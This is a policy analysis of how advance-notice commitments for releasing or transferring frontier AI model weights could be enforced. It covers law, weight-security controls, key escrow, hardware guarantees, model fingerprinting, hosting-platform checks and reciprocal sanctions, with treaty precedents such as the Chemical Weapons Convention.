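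Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework breaks the law. If a developer put a notice commitment in its framework, the state's attorney general could enforce it. But the law lets the developer change its framework and publish the new version up to 30 days later. The developer could drop the commitment, release the weights the next day and tell the public about the change afterwards.

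Investors may have a claim if a company misleads them about something important to its share value. In an ordinary American securities fraud case, they must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result. One late notice would rarely affect a share price much, unless it led to a ban or the loss of a major contract. The rules are stricter for a company's first public share offering, because investors can sue the company over an important false statement in its registration documents without proving intent to deceive. A company preparing an offering, as Anthropic has been, would have good reason to check that its claims about notice were true. Its lawyers might also advise it to add that it can change its practices at any time, which would reduce the risk of a lawsuit but leave the promise worth very little.

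## Can technical controls enforce notice?

Technical controls can hold weights back until the notice period ends, or help investigators trace a copy after someone has passed it on. Holding weights back is more useful because it works while they are still secret, whereas tracing comes after a breach and can only make a penalty more likely. Either control does little to enforce notice if the developer runs it alone and can switch it off, so someone outside the company needs a role in running it.

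### Approval by several people

Anthropic already requires two people to agree before anyone can access its model weights. According to a security report it published in May 2025, an employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account is therefore less likely to reach the weights.

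A developer could add a rule that the second approver refuses any release or transfer until the notice has been on file for 30 days. This would stop a sales team unaware of the commitment from sending a customer the weights too early. The record of requests would also give an auditor a dated list of who had access and why. But both approvers work for the developer, and a chief executive who wants to publish early can tell both to approve. The rule would bind the company much more firmly if an outsider had to give the second approval.

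Anthropic's measures also do not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can ask for temporary access. These insiders are among the people who matter most for notice, because they would carry out an authorised transfer. The measures do not aim to stop hackers from states that single out the company either. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out an early version of a much stricter standard, which aims to protect AI systems from even the most capable states. A developer that met it would find it harder to pass off an early release as a theft, because outsiders would doubt that anyone could have stolen the weights.

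### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems where it keeps its weights. Because the weights are large, a low limit makes copying them out slow and gives security staff time to notice and block it. In May 2025, Anthropic called these limits preliminary but expected them to become tight enough to make stealing the weights undetected very difficult.

The full version of GLM-5.3 takes up about 1,500 gigabytes. To make sending out a copy take at least 30 days, a developer would have to limit outgoing data to 50 gigabytes a day, or about 4.6 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections. A limit based on the most compressed version, at 217 gigabytes, would be about 7 gigabytes a day. That is still more than a billion words of text, so a small hosted service could send its answers within the limit. A service with hundreds of millions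 of users would exceed it, so its developer would have to treat answers to users separately from other traffic.

These network limits slow down thieves, but the developer sets them and can raise them for a transfer it wants to make. They would be more useful for enforcing notice if traffic records went automatically to the auditor, who could ask about any large unexplained movement of data. The limits also depend on physical security. Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres to its safety roadmap as it built more of its own.

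### Delayed key release

A developer could give up some of its control by encrypting the weights and splitting the key with an outside custodian, such as a bank. An encrypted file is useless without its key, which is a very long number. The simplest way to split the key is to add a random number of the same length to it and drop any extra leading digit. The custodian gets the random number and the developer gets the sum. Neither can learn anything about the key from one number alone, but anyone who has both numbers can recover the key by subtraction.

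Encryption and key sharing are old techniques, but no developer is known to use them to enforce notice. Suppose a developer wants to give a foreign customer a copy of a covered model on 31 March, after 30 days' notice. The example below shows who could defeat each step of the process.

| Date | What happens | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March | The developer encrypts a copy of the weights, gives the custodian its share of the key and deletes the whole key. An auditor checks this. | The developer, by keeping the whole key; the auditor, by overlooking it |
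| 1 March | The developer gives notice and includes a hash, a short code that identifies the encrypted file. The Notified Party signs a dated receipt. | The Notified Party, by giving the receipt a false date or refusing to sign it |
| 2 March | Two employees approve the transfer of the encrypted file to the customer. | The two employees, by agreeing to send a usable copy instead |
| 2 to 30 March | The custodian keeps its share. | The custodian, by handing it over early |
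| 31 March | The custodian checks the receipt, then the custodian and the developer send their shares to the customer, which unlocks the file. | The custodian, by refusing to act or losing its share |
| Afterwards | The customer uses the weights. | The customer, by passing them on |

The custodian should not be the Notified Party, because a government that held part of the key could block the transfer by doing nothing. That would turn a notice requirement into a licensing requirement. The custodian should have to release its share of the key on the agreed date unless a court orders it to wait. This would also make injunctions more useful, because a custodian such as a London bank would obey an English court even if a foreign developer did not.

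A single custodian might be unreachable on the day or help the developer cheat. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a secret among several holders so that any group of a chosen size can rebuild it, while a smaller group learns nothing. Suppose three custodians hold the outside share and any two can release it. If each has a 5% chance of being unavailable on 31 March, and these chances are independent, the chance that the transfer fails drops from 5% to about 0.7%. If each has a 2% chance of helping the developer cheat, the chance that at least two do is about 0.1%. The chances would not be fully independent, since one government could put pressure on all three.

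The closest published proposals, reviewed by Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, would allow a large training run to start only after several parties had approved it cryptographically. Ansari considers this speculative because nobody has built a prototype and it is unclear who should choose the parties or what should happen if one of them does not respond. Delayed key release looks easier, since the custodians act only once per transfer and an hour's delay would hardly matter. It would still need a rule for what happens if a custodian does not respond.

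The first row of the table is the weakest. The developer needs a usable copy of the model during the notice period to test it, improve it and perhaps run a hosted service, so the encryption restricts the customer much more reliably than the developer.

### Using weights without being able to copy them

The developer's own copy would be less of a problem if the developer could run the model without being able to take the weights away. Confidential computing partly makes this possible by using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that shields a computation from the rest of the machine. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, already offers confidential computing on its graphics processors (GPUs), and cloud companies sell services based on similar protections.

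These products suit a different problem, however. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that chip designers have tended to favour speed over resistance to physical attack, so users still have to trust the cloud provider to guard the machines. A hospital that rents servers may accept that, but a notice commitment has to bind the owner of the machines, who is often the developer.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is more optimistic and argues that developers can protect weights on today's hardware, without chips made specially for governance. It mentions Keyfort, a system that adds secure timekeeping and protection against cloning to an experimental open-source design. Both features would help with a standstill. The two views are compatible if present hardware can restrain an ordinary customer but not a determined owner or a state. Model size has been another obstacle, because frontier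 models need many chips and, in April 2025, confidential computing on GPUs did not yet work across several chips at once. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support this.

### Hardware-enabled guarantees

Specially designed chips could restrain the owner too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. It sits between the chip and the outside world, where it can inspect and encrypt everything that goes in or out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also permanently disable the chip. The design would be open source so that distrustful governments could check it.

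The feature most relevant to notice is the binding commitment, a rule that an owner places on its own chips for a fixed period. The owner cannot remove the rule before the period ends, and other parties can verify that it is in force. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes binding commitments as a way for owners to show that they will not break norms on AI development or deployment in the near future.

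A developer could use the same feature for a standstill, though this extends Petrie and colleagues' idea. It could commit its chips for two years not to let the weights of any covered model out unless they receive a receipt that the Notified Party signed at least 30 days earlier. The developer could then no longer withdraw its commitment one day and publish the weights the next. Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners renew a commitment some time before it expires, so that others have warning if an owner plans to stop. If a developer normally renewed at least 30 days before expiry, a failure to renew by then would itself serve as notice.

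Such a rule needs a clock that the owner cannot change. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable real-time clock among the requirements for any guarantee that depends on time. The rule should also require a valid receipt before the weights can leave, rather than allow them to leave by default and rely on an order to stop them. Petrie and colleagues similarly think that a licence to use chips can be reliable only if it expires, because the owner controls which messages reach the device.

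The devices could also stop weights from moving to unapproved hardware. The sending device would encrypt the weights so that only one receiving device could unlock them, and it would log every transfer. The developer could then prove that a model had gone only to devices on a list. A foreign customer could use its copy in private but could not pass it on, which would address the case in the last row of the table. Aarne and Petrie compare the result to a wall around a group of trusted devices.

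An open release is different, because the devices have to let the weights out on the release date. The public will then download them to ordinary computers, where the devices have no effect. For open releases, hardware could therefore enforce only the 30-day wait.

### What exists today

Anthropic uses two-party approval and limits on outgoing data, and confidential computing is commercially available. According to Petrie and colleagues, researchers have used existing confidential computing to build a prototype for private testing, in which the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the test questions. A developer could use this to prove the test results in its notice without handing over the model.

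The guarantee processor is still a proposal. Ansari, who rates 20 mechanisms from deployable to speculative, classes it as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they accept that early versions may have to compromise on security and that very strong physical protection could take several years to achieve.

Widespread use would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that developing such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. If work had started when his paper appeared in April 2026, enough chips would be in use between late 2031 and early 2034. To speed this up, Petrie and colleagues recommend that governments create demand for the technology, for instance by requiring hardware security features in export rules. The Biden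 administration's January 2025 export rule, since abandoned, would have required some foreign data centres to limit access to controlled weights to a "narrow, well-defined API", so that even a dishonest employee could not steal them.

In the meantime, hardware that reveals tampering may be good enough. Ansari thinks this is the right standard for governance, as in nuclear inspections, because perfectly tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic. It would fit well with a contract, because the parties could agree that a broken seal triggers payment of the bond unless the developer can explain it, although this would not bring the weights back.

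### Copies and training runs outside the scheme

The hardware can protect only the weights inside it, so a developer with a usable copy elsewhere could still publish without notice. That copy might be a backup, a checkpoint from late in training or a version on a cloud host's machines. Existing models are therefore hard to cover, because their weights have already been on ordinary computers. The scheme would work better for a new model trained from the start on guaranteed chips.

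Weights are also harder to contain than training runs. Aarne and Petrie note that secretly training a powerful model would take many compromised devices, whereas one may be enough to let a finished model out. They suggest thoroughly testing about one in every 1,000 new devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of testing at least one of them would be about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000), compared with 0.1% if they had tampered with only one. Aarne and Petrie would add other safeguards, including a chip registry, cameras and random visits to data centres, so the scheme would not depend on this test alone.

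A developer could also train a model entirely on ordinary chips, and the commitment on its guaranteed chips would not cover that model. Aarne and Petrie therefore want other evidence that no large training run is happening outside the trusted devices. Possible sources include data centres' heavy electricity use and the records cloud companies already keep of what customers rent. In one set of experiments that Ansari describes, software recognised AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested this kind of detection on operators who are trying to hide their work, and no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

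A hidden training run would be easier to discover after an open release than after a private transfer, because outsiders could see the released model. If all of the developer's public models should match a recorded run, one that doesn't must have been trained elsewhere.

### Fingerprints, watermarks and ancestry

If a copy gets out anyway, investigators can try to trace where it came from using fingerprints or watermarks. A fingerprint is a trait the model already has, such as a pattern in its weights or answers. A watermark is a mark the developer adds, though some researchers also call added marks fingerprints.

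The clearest error rates come from statistical tests of whether two models share an origin. Training normally starts from random weights, so two models trained separately from the start should have no detailed resemblance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares a pair of models with simulated pairs that would be just as likely if the two models were unrelated. In the simplest version, if the real pair is more alike than all of 99 simulated pairs, the p-value is 0.01, which means that unrelated models would give such a result at most 1% of the time. Investigators can therefore choose their rate of false matches in advance, provided that the test's assumptions about the models' design and training hold.

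The test still worked after one of the models had been heavily fine-tuned. A more flexible version, which makes fewer assumptions but gives no exact p-value, can also find which parts of one model come from another. It identified the parts of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta kept when it cut the model down to make Llama 3.2-3B. Comparing many models this way could help reconstruct a family tree where public records are missing. A match does not show which model came first, so investigators would also need dates or other evidence.

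A 1% rate of false matches is too high for large searches. At that rate, comparing one model with the roughly 2.1 million repositories on Hugging Face would produce about 21,000 false matches. A rate of one in a million would produce about two.

These comparisons require the suspect model's weights, which investigators will not have if a customer keeps a secret copy on its own servers. If the customer offers a service based on the model, investigators can study the service's answers instead. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes prompts designed to make a model and its descendants consistently prefer one word or word fragment over another. In experiments on five base models and about 700 suspect models, the method did better than three earlier ones. The researchers set the threshold for a match using models they knew were unrelated, which is a sensible way to limit false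 accusations.

Ordinary changes to a model can weaken the evidence. Besides fine-tuning models, users often compress them, prune them by removing some weights, or merge them with others. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes that extensive further training and the removal of whole blocks of weights can substantially change the features that weight-based fingerprints rely on. Marks added to a model may survive milder changes. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), the marks remained after compression, and most survived fine-tuning on two public datasets, one of general instructions and one of medical conversations.

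Watermarks that show up in a model's text have done worse. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested the available methods for building such watermarks into weights against compression, pruning, merging and fine-tuning in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*. Most withstood some of these changes, but none withstood them all. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) offers a method meant to survive merging and tests it in more realistic conditions, including several rounds of merging with different fine-tuned models. A watermark that survives merging might still not survive compression, pruning or fine-tuning.

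### What a match can prove

A fingerprint match can show that a copy came from the developer's model, but a notice case depends on who transferred it and when. Suppose the weights in the earlier example appear on a file-sharing site on 20 June. If the developer had also given identical copies to other customers, the fingerprint would match them all and could not show whose copy was posted.

If each customer's copy carried its own watermark, investigators would at least know which customer to start with. But the watermark would be the same whether the customer released the weights, an employee took them, or a thief broke into the customer's servers. The illustrative clause partly deals with this problem by requiring a developer to prove any theft it claims, and a contract could require the same of customers.

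The date of the transfer is harder to establish. The upload proves that someone had the weights by 20 June, but the customer was entitled to a usable copy from 31 March. The file doesn't show whether the customer first received one on 5 March, before the standstill ended. Investigators would need the developer's access requests, its traffic records or a witness to establish that. They would also need such evidence to establish intent, because an accidental upload and a deliberate one can contain identical weights.

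False accusations are also a risk. *SELF* (2025) reports that many fingerprints based on a model's internal structure produce too many false matches, and that some methods let a dishonest accuser make unrelated models look alike. It proposes a method that uses only the weights, which leaves the accuser less to manipulate. If a developer could lose its bond over a match, an independent laboratory should run the test, and the contract should specify the method and threshold in advance.

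Better tracing would therefore have a modest effect on deterrence. In the earlier example of a secret transfer, increasing the chance of attribution from 80% to 95% raises the overall chance of punishment from 20% to about 24% and lowers the penalty needed from $230 million to about $190 million. Audits that uncovered more of the transfers would improve deterrence more.

### Checks by hosting platforms

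Hugging Face could ask for proof of notice before it accepts the weights of a frontier model. The proof could be a receipt signed by the Notified Party, which would only need to show a date and the hash of the file to be published. The platform could check both automatically without seeing the confidential notice. Most uploaded models are far too weak to raise the concerns that notice is meant to address, so the platform could limit the check to very large models and to developers that have made a notice commitment.

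The platform could also look for leaked copies that strangers upload. Developers would have to give it fingerprints of their unreleased models, which it could compare with each large new file. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that seems suited to this because it works on the stored weights, without running the model. The paper reports that related models scored as highly similar and were clearly separated from unrelated ones. A person should still review any match before the platform rejects an upload.

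Giving platforms a larger role has some official support. According to Tse and colleagues, the Chinese standards body TC260 recommends that developers and open-source communities work together more closely to disclose risks and define prohibited uses. The recommendation, as they describe it, does not include proof of notice, but such rules could add it.

Platform checks would work best on developers that want a wide audience and a good reputation. They would catch mistakes, such as an engineer uploading the files a week early. But a platform controls only its own site. Other sites may host copies without requiring proof of notice, and direct file sharing involves no host that could require it. Mistral chose to release Mixtral by direct file sharing, so even a respectable developer may not need a platform. If only one platform required proof, some developers would move to a competitor.

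Cloud companies could apply a similar check by refusing to run a covered model until 30 days after the notice. Ansari considers it highly feasible for them to refuse to host unlicensed models, since they already suspend accounts and restrict access to chips. The delay would reduce what a developer gains by publishing early. If it cut the gain in the earlier example from $50 million to $20 million, the total loss needed to deter early publication would be about $22 million, assuming a 90% chance of punishment. Lost cooperation would account for $20 million of that, so a penalty of about $2 million would be enough. Cloud companies in other countries might not take part, and the check would not affect attackers who run the model on their own machines.

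## Can reciprocal sanctions enforce notice?

Cloud companies and hosting platforms can refuse to serve a developer that skips notice, but only on their own machines and sites. Two developers or two governments can go further by promising notice to each other. Each then has a reason to keep its promise, because if it doesn't, it could lose something the other supplies, such as notice of the other's releases, incident reports, model access, chips, cloud services or a market. These reciprocal sanctions matter most between states, because no court can make the United States or China honour a promise to the other.

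### How reciprocity works

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied reciprocity through computer tournaments, described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Programs played many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate (3 points each in Axelrod's version) than if both cheat (1 point each), but each does best by cheating a partner who cooperates (5 points for the cheat and none for the partner). The winning program was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod showed that a player facing tit for tat cannot do better than to cooperate every time, as long as each round counts at least two-thirds as much as the one before.

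The same logic applies to notice. Suppose that giving notice costs a developer $4 million in delay, and receiving it is worth $10 million in better preparation. Two developers that exchange notices then each gain $6 million per exchange. If one skips a notice, it saves $4 million, but it loses $6 million at every later exchange if the other stops giving notice for good. Expecting one more exchange is therefore enough reason to give notice. But if publishing early is worth $50 million, as in the earlier example, the developer has to expect at least nine more exchanges. With a release every six months, those would take more than four years, a long time in AI.

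Thomas Schelling suggested in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that parties who distrust each other can divide a large bargain into small steps, so that neither risks much at a time. Developers could similarly exchange short monthly statements of what they plan to release. This would help build a habit of giving notice, but it would not make the most dangerous release less tempting.

The exchange of notices also has to be fairly even. Most leading American developers keep their weights private, while Chinese developers often publish theirs, so Chinese developers would send many notices of open releases and receive few. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that an agreement would be easier to reach if both countries had frontier open-weight models, because their commitments would then be comparable.

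### What punishment costs the punisher

Sanctions usually hurt both sides. A chipmaker loses sales, a cloud company loses a customer, and a government that stops exchanging notices loses information it wanted. Once the weights are out, a punisher that cares only about its own future will act only if

q × v > c

Here c is what the punisher loses by punishing, v is what it gains if the offender complies again, and q is the chance that punishment achieves this. Some offenders would comply again anyway, so q should count only the increase in that chance over doing nothing.

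Suppose, again for illustration, that the punisher loses 8 by punishing a breach and gains 20 if compliance resumes. If q is 0.3, the expected benefit is 6, so the punisher does better by not punishing the breach. If q is 0.5, the expected benefit is 10 and punishment is worthwhile. The threat becomes credible once q rises above 0.4.

After a release, renewed compliance can only provide notice of later releases. If the offender is about to close or has no other dangerous model, v is small and the punisher has little reason to act. A government that deals with many developers has more reason to punish than a single customer does, because other developers are watching. If punishing one developer also improves the others' behaviour, and that improvement is worth 3, the total benefit at q = 0.3 rises to 9, just above the cost.

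A sanction that harms the punisher less can also be more credible. If the punisher loses 4 by imposing it and it works just as often, it is worthwhile even at q = 0.3. The offender must still lose enough to satisfy the developer's compliance condition, so the best sanctions impose a large loss on the offender and a small one on the punisher.

A developer that imposes a sanction can also exempt safety work from it. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, alleging a breach of its terms, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

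### Answering a release with a release

Publishing another model without notice would be the most literal tit-for-tat response to an unannounced release, but a bad sanction. If an American company published its own weights to punish a Chinese developer, attackers would have two new models instead of one. The company would lose sales of hosted access, and the Chinese developer could download the model too. Tit for tat also requires a player to stop punishing when the other cooperates again, but published weights cannot be withdrawn.

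Withholding notice in return does less damage, but it still hurts bystanders such as hospitals and software maintainers, who lose their warning. A better sanction is to withhold commercial benefits while still sending notice of the most dangerous models.

### Chemicals and missiles

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets the same notice period as the illustrative clause for transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, describes these in *Controlled Chemicals* as including chemicals that are, or could easily become, chemical weapons and have very few peaceful uses.

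According to the treaty text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a member state may send these chemicals only to another member, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The recipient may not pass them on to a third country. Both states must notify the OPCW's secretariat at least 30 days before the transfer and declare the year's transfers within 90 days after the year ends. The annex does not let the secretariat refuse a transfer, so the international rule requires notice but not a licence.

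Because both states report each transfer, the OPCW can compare their accounts. It also inspects facilities that make the chemicals. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) includes guidance on resolving discrepancies in transfers, which suggests the accounts do not always match. The treaty binds states, so each state has to make its own companies cooperate. The American regulation in CustomsMobile's *Advance notification and annual report of all exports and imports*, for example, requires anyone who plans to export or import a Schedule 1 chemical to notify the government. Two governments that agreed to exchange notices about model weights would need similar domestic rules.

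If a state persistently breaks the Chemical Weapons Convention, the members can suspend some of its rights or refer the matter to the United Nations. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 for using chemical weapons, not for a late notice. There seems to be no public count of late or missing transfer notices.

The 30-day notice period was too rigid for saxitoxin, a shellfish toxin. Since October 1999, states have been able to send up to 5 milligrams of it for medical or diagnostic purposes if they give notice by the time of transfer. A notice commitment for model weights might need a similar exception for a security team that urgently needs a model to investigate an attack.

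The 1988 missile agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is much less demanding. The *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, as published by the U.S. Department of State, requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before it launches a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine. The notice includes the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will come down. For a submarine, the launch area can be as broad as a quarter of an ocean. The agreement provides for consultations but not for inspections or penalties, and either side can leave on 12 months' notice.

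*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) found no reported disruptions to launch notices between the United States and Russia since 1988. In February 2023 Russia stopped implementing New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the two countries, but it says it kept sending the notices. Most information about compliance is confidential, but each side watches for launches and would probably have complained about a missing notice.

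The agreement may have lasted because it is so modest. The two countries also tried to set up a broader system of notices before and after launches, and a joint centre in Moscow for sharing early-warning data. Those plans failed because of disputes over missile defence, funding, liability and tax.

### A sanction that may have worked

Russia withheld notices as a sanction under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary 2002 arrangement in which states announce missile and space launches beforehand. It began sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, citing U.S. noncompliance as one reason. Arms Control Association's *Russia Halts Missile Launch Notices* reports that the United States and other members were not fully meeting their commitments. The United States had been waiting for a separate agreement with Russia before taking part.

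In 2010 the United States agreed to send notices of its missile launches, partly to encourage Russia to resume its own, according to The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*. Russia's sanction may have contributed to the decision, but by then the United States had a new president and had just signed New START. The sanction also affected states that had done nothing wrong, because Russia stopped sending notices to any member.

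### Notices of exports

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers a subject closer to model weights, because its members coordinate controls on software and technology as well as physical goods. Its 42 members include the United States and Russia but not China. Under its founding document, the *Initial Elements* of 1996, members report decisions after making them. A member that refuses to license the export of a sensitive item to a non-member should tell the other members within 60 days, and preferably within 30. If another member approves essentially the same export within three years of the refusal, it should report the approval on the same timetable.

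Each member still decides for itself what to export, and the arrangement has no inspections or penalties. Its notices are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how well members comply. Decisions need every member's agreement, and since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several members have adopted new controls outside the arrangement.

A government could learn from a similar report that a foreign developer had made a private transfer that one of its own developers had refused to make. But the report would come after the transfer, so it would mainly help governments decide whom to trust next time.

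| Agreement | Timing | Verification | Response to breach | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 1 transfers | At least 30 days before, with an exception for saxitoxin | Notices from both states, yearly declarations, inspections | Suspension of rights or referral to the United Nations | No public count of late notices |
| 1988 launch agreement | At least 24 hours before | No inspections; each side can watch for launches | Consultations; exit on 12 months' notice | No reported disruptions |
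| Wassenaar Arrangement | After the decision, within 60 days for individual reports | None | No penalty | Confidential; disputes have slowed new controls |

### Why copied files are different

Inspectors can compare how much of a chemical a factory made, used and shipped, but they can't detect a copied file this way. Comparing notices from the developer and the recipient would reveal mistakes and cases where only one of them was dishonest, but not transfers that both had agreed to hide. Chips that logged every transfer could help detect those. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations of agreements on AI hardware, and the agencies could also look for secret transfers.

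An open release is more like a missile launch because everyone can see it. But a state that announces a missile test also protects itself, since its rival might otherwise mistake the test for an attack. A developer that announces a release mostly protects other people, and it has to wait before releasing. The good record of the 1988 agreement is therefore weak evidence that developers would give notice without some penalty. The 24-hour notice period would also be far too short for weights, because software maintainers need time to make repairs, while a missile notice only has to prevent a misunderstanding.

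### American leverage over Chinese developers

The United States has already threatened Chinese developers with sanctions, but over distillation rather than notice. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of using distillation to steal American research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* (2026). Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reported that by mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on its Entity List over distillation. Foreign companies on that list generally cannot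 receive American technology without a licence.

Limits on computing power could hurt these developers more. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. If Moonshot AI lost all overseas computing power, the usual interval between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year, according to a person familiar with its operations cited in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Going from two major releases a year to one or fewer would be a severe penalty for failing to give notice.

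Other developers would lose less. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, said Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its chips. The threat could weaken over time, because restrictions give Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy while it built up its own industry. He thought that industry was many years behind.

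A sanction also needs a believable promise to spare those who comply. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling pointed out that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if that person expects to be safe after stopping. The United States restricts China's access to chips because it wants to stay ahead in AI, and it would probably continue even if every Chinese developer gave perfect notice. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson described a related problem by comparing business guarantees to hostages. A good hostage is precious to the side that gives it up but not to the side that holds it, because the holder might otherwise want to keep it. Chinese access to chips is a poor hostage because many American officials would prefer to cut it off anyway.

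The new rule might offer a way around this. Some data-centre operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to keep serving Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department will consider each request separately. It could approve operators whose customers agree to give notice, and withdraw approval if a customer breaks that agreement. This would give Chinese developers a reason to comply. But China would probably see it as another American restriction unless American developers accepted a similar duty.

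### The US–China incident channel

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, took a step towards exchanging warnings in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). They also agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The channel's scope is unclear. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defined an "incident", which could mean a stolen model, a cyberattack or a market crash. As of 17 November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

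Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards, he reported one main AI result, an agreement that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Neither government appears to have announced an agreement on notice of releases or transfers by early December. The two leaders expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

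A channel for reporting incidents could also carry advance notices. In September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in their capitals. Eight months later, they signed the missile agreement that relies on the centres. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023), the centres now handle many other notifications, and staff test the line every two hours. A notice about weights could be a short message giving the model's name, the planned release date and the capability that crossed the threshold.

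China may be reluctant to commit to giving notice. Alberque and colleagues report that it has avoided a missile-launch notification agreement with the United States, possibly because advance notice would help American intelligence agencies watch its tests. China also cut off defence contacts in August 2022 and refused most senior contact until Xi Jinping met Joe Biden in November 2023. They quote a Pentagon report which concludes that China uses such contacts to reward or punish the United States. The report gives only the American view, but it suggests that China might suspend AI notices during an unrelated dispute.

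China does sometimes give notice, however. It signed an agreement with Russia in 2009 to notify each other of missile launches, and it notified the United States and several other countries before it tested a long-range missile over the Pacific in 2024. Notices about weights might survive political quarrels better if technical agencies exchanged them. Alberque and colleagues think the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea may have lasted because the two navies negotiated and ran it themselves.

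### Mistaken accusations and proportionate responses

Governments can punish the wrong party. In October 2026 the US State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. The department said one of them, the start-up programme MiraclePlus, had invested in Ding's company. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reported that MiraclePlus denied this and said nobody had contacted it before the sanctions. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" in response. The department may be right about the investment, but the dispute escalated before any neutral party had examined the evidence.

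False accusations could be common if breaches are rare. Suppose developers make 1,000 private transfers and break the commitment in 10 of them. Investigators catch 8 of the 10 breaches but also wrongly flag 2% of the other 990 transfers. They would make about 28 accusations, about 20 of them false. A government should therefore treat a suspicious result as a reason to investigate, and let the accused developer see the evidence before imposing a sanction.

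Mistakes are especially dangerous under strict tit for tat, because each side can see the other's punishment as a new breach and respond again. Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod found in 1995 that the strategy copes better with mistakes if a player either lets some breaches pass or accepts punishment for its own mistakes without retaliating. India and Pakistan seem to show some of this tolerance. Each has complained that the other failed to announce missile launches, but their 2005 notice agreement has survived.

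International law also limits retaliation for a breach of a binding agreement. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, let both sides resume their duties afterwards. Publishing weights in retaliation would fail the second requirement. A government might instead begin by asking for an explanation within two days. For a proven breach, it could suspend a commercial benefit and restore it once the developer had given notice on time for its next two releases.

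Proportionate sanctions may be too weak to deter hidden transfers. The $250 million loss needed in the earlier example is five times the developer's gain, which could look excessive to the other government. More inspections would be better than harsher sanctions.

### Countries outside the agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the important developers. Hedlin cites a count of 59 significant AI models from the United States in a year, 35 from China, and one each from France and the United Kingdom. But one unannounced release from another country could make the notice period pointless for a similar model. Developers might also move to a country that does not require notice.

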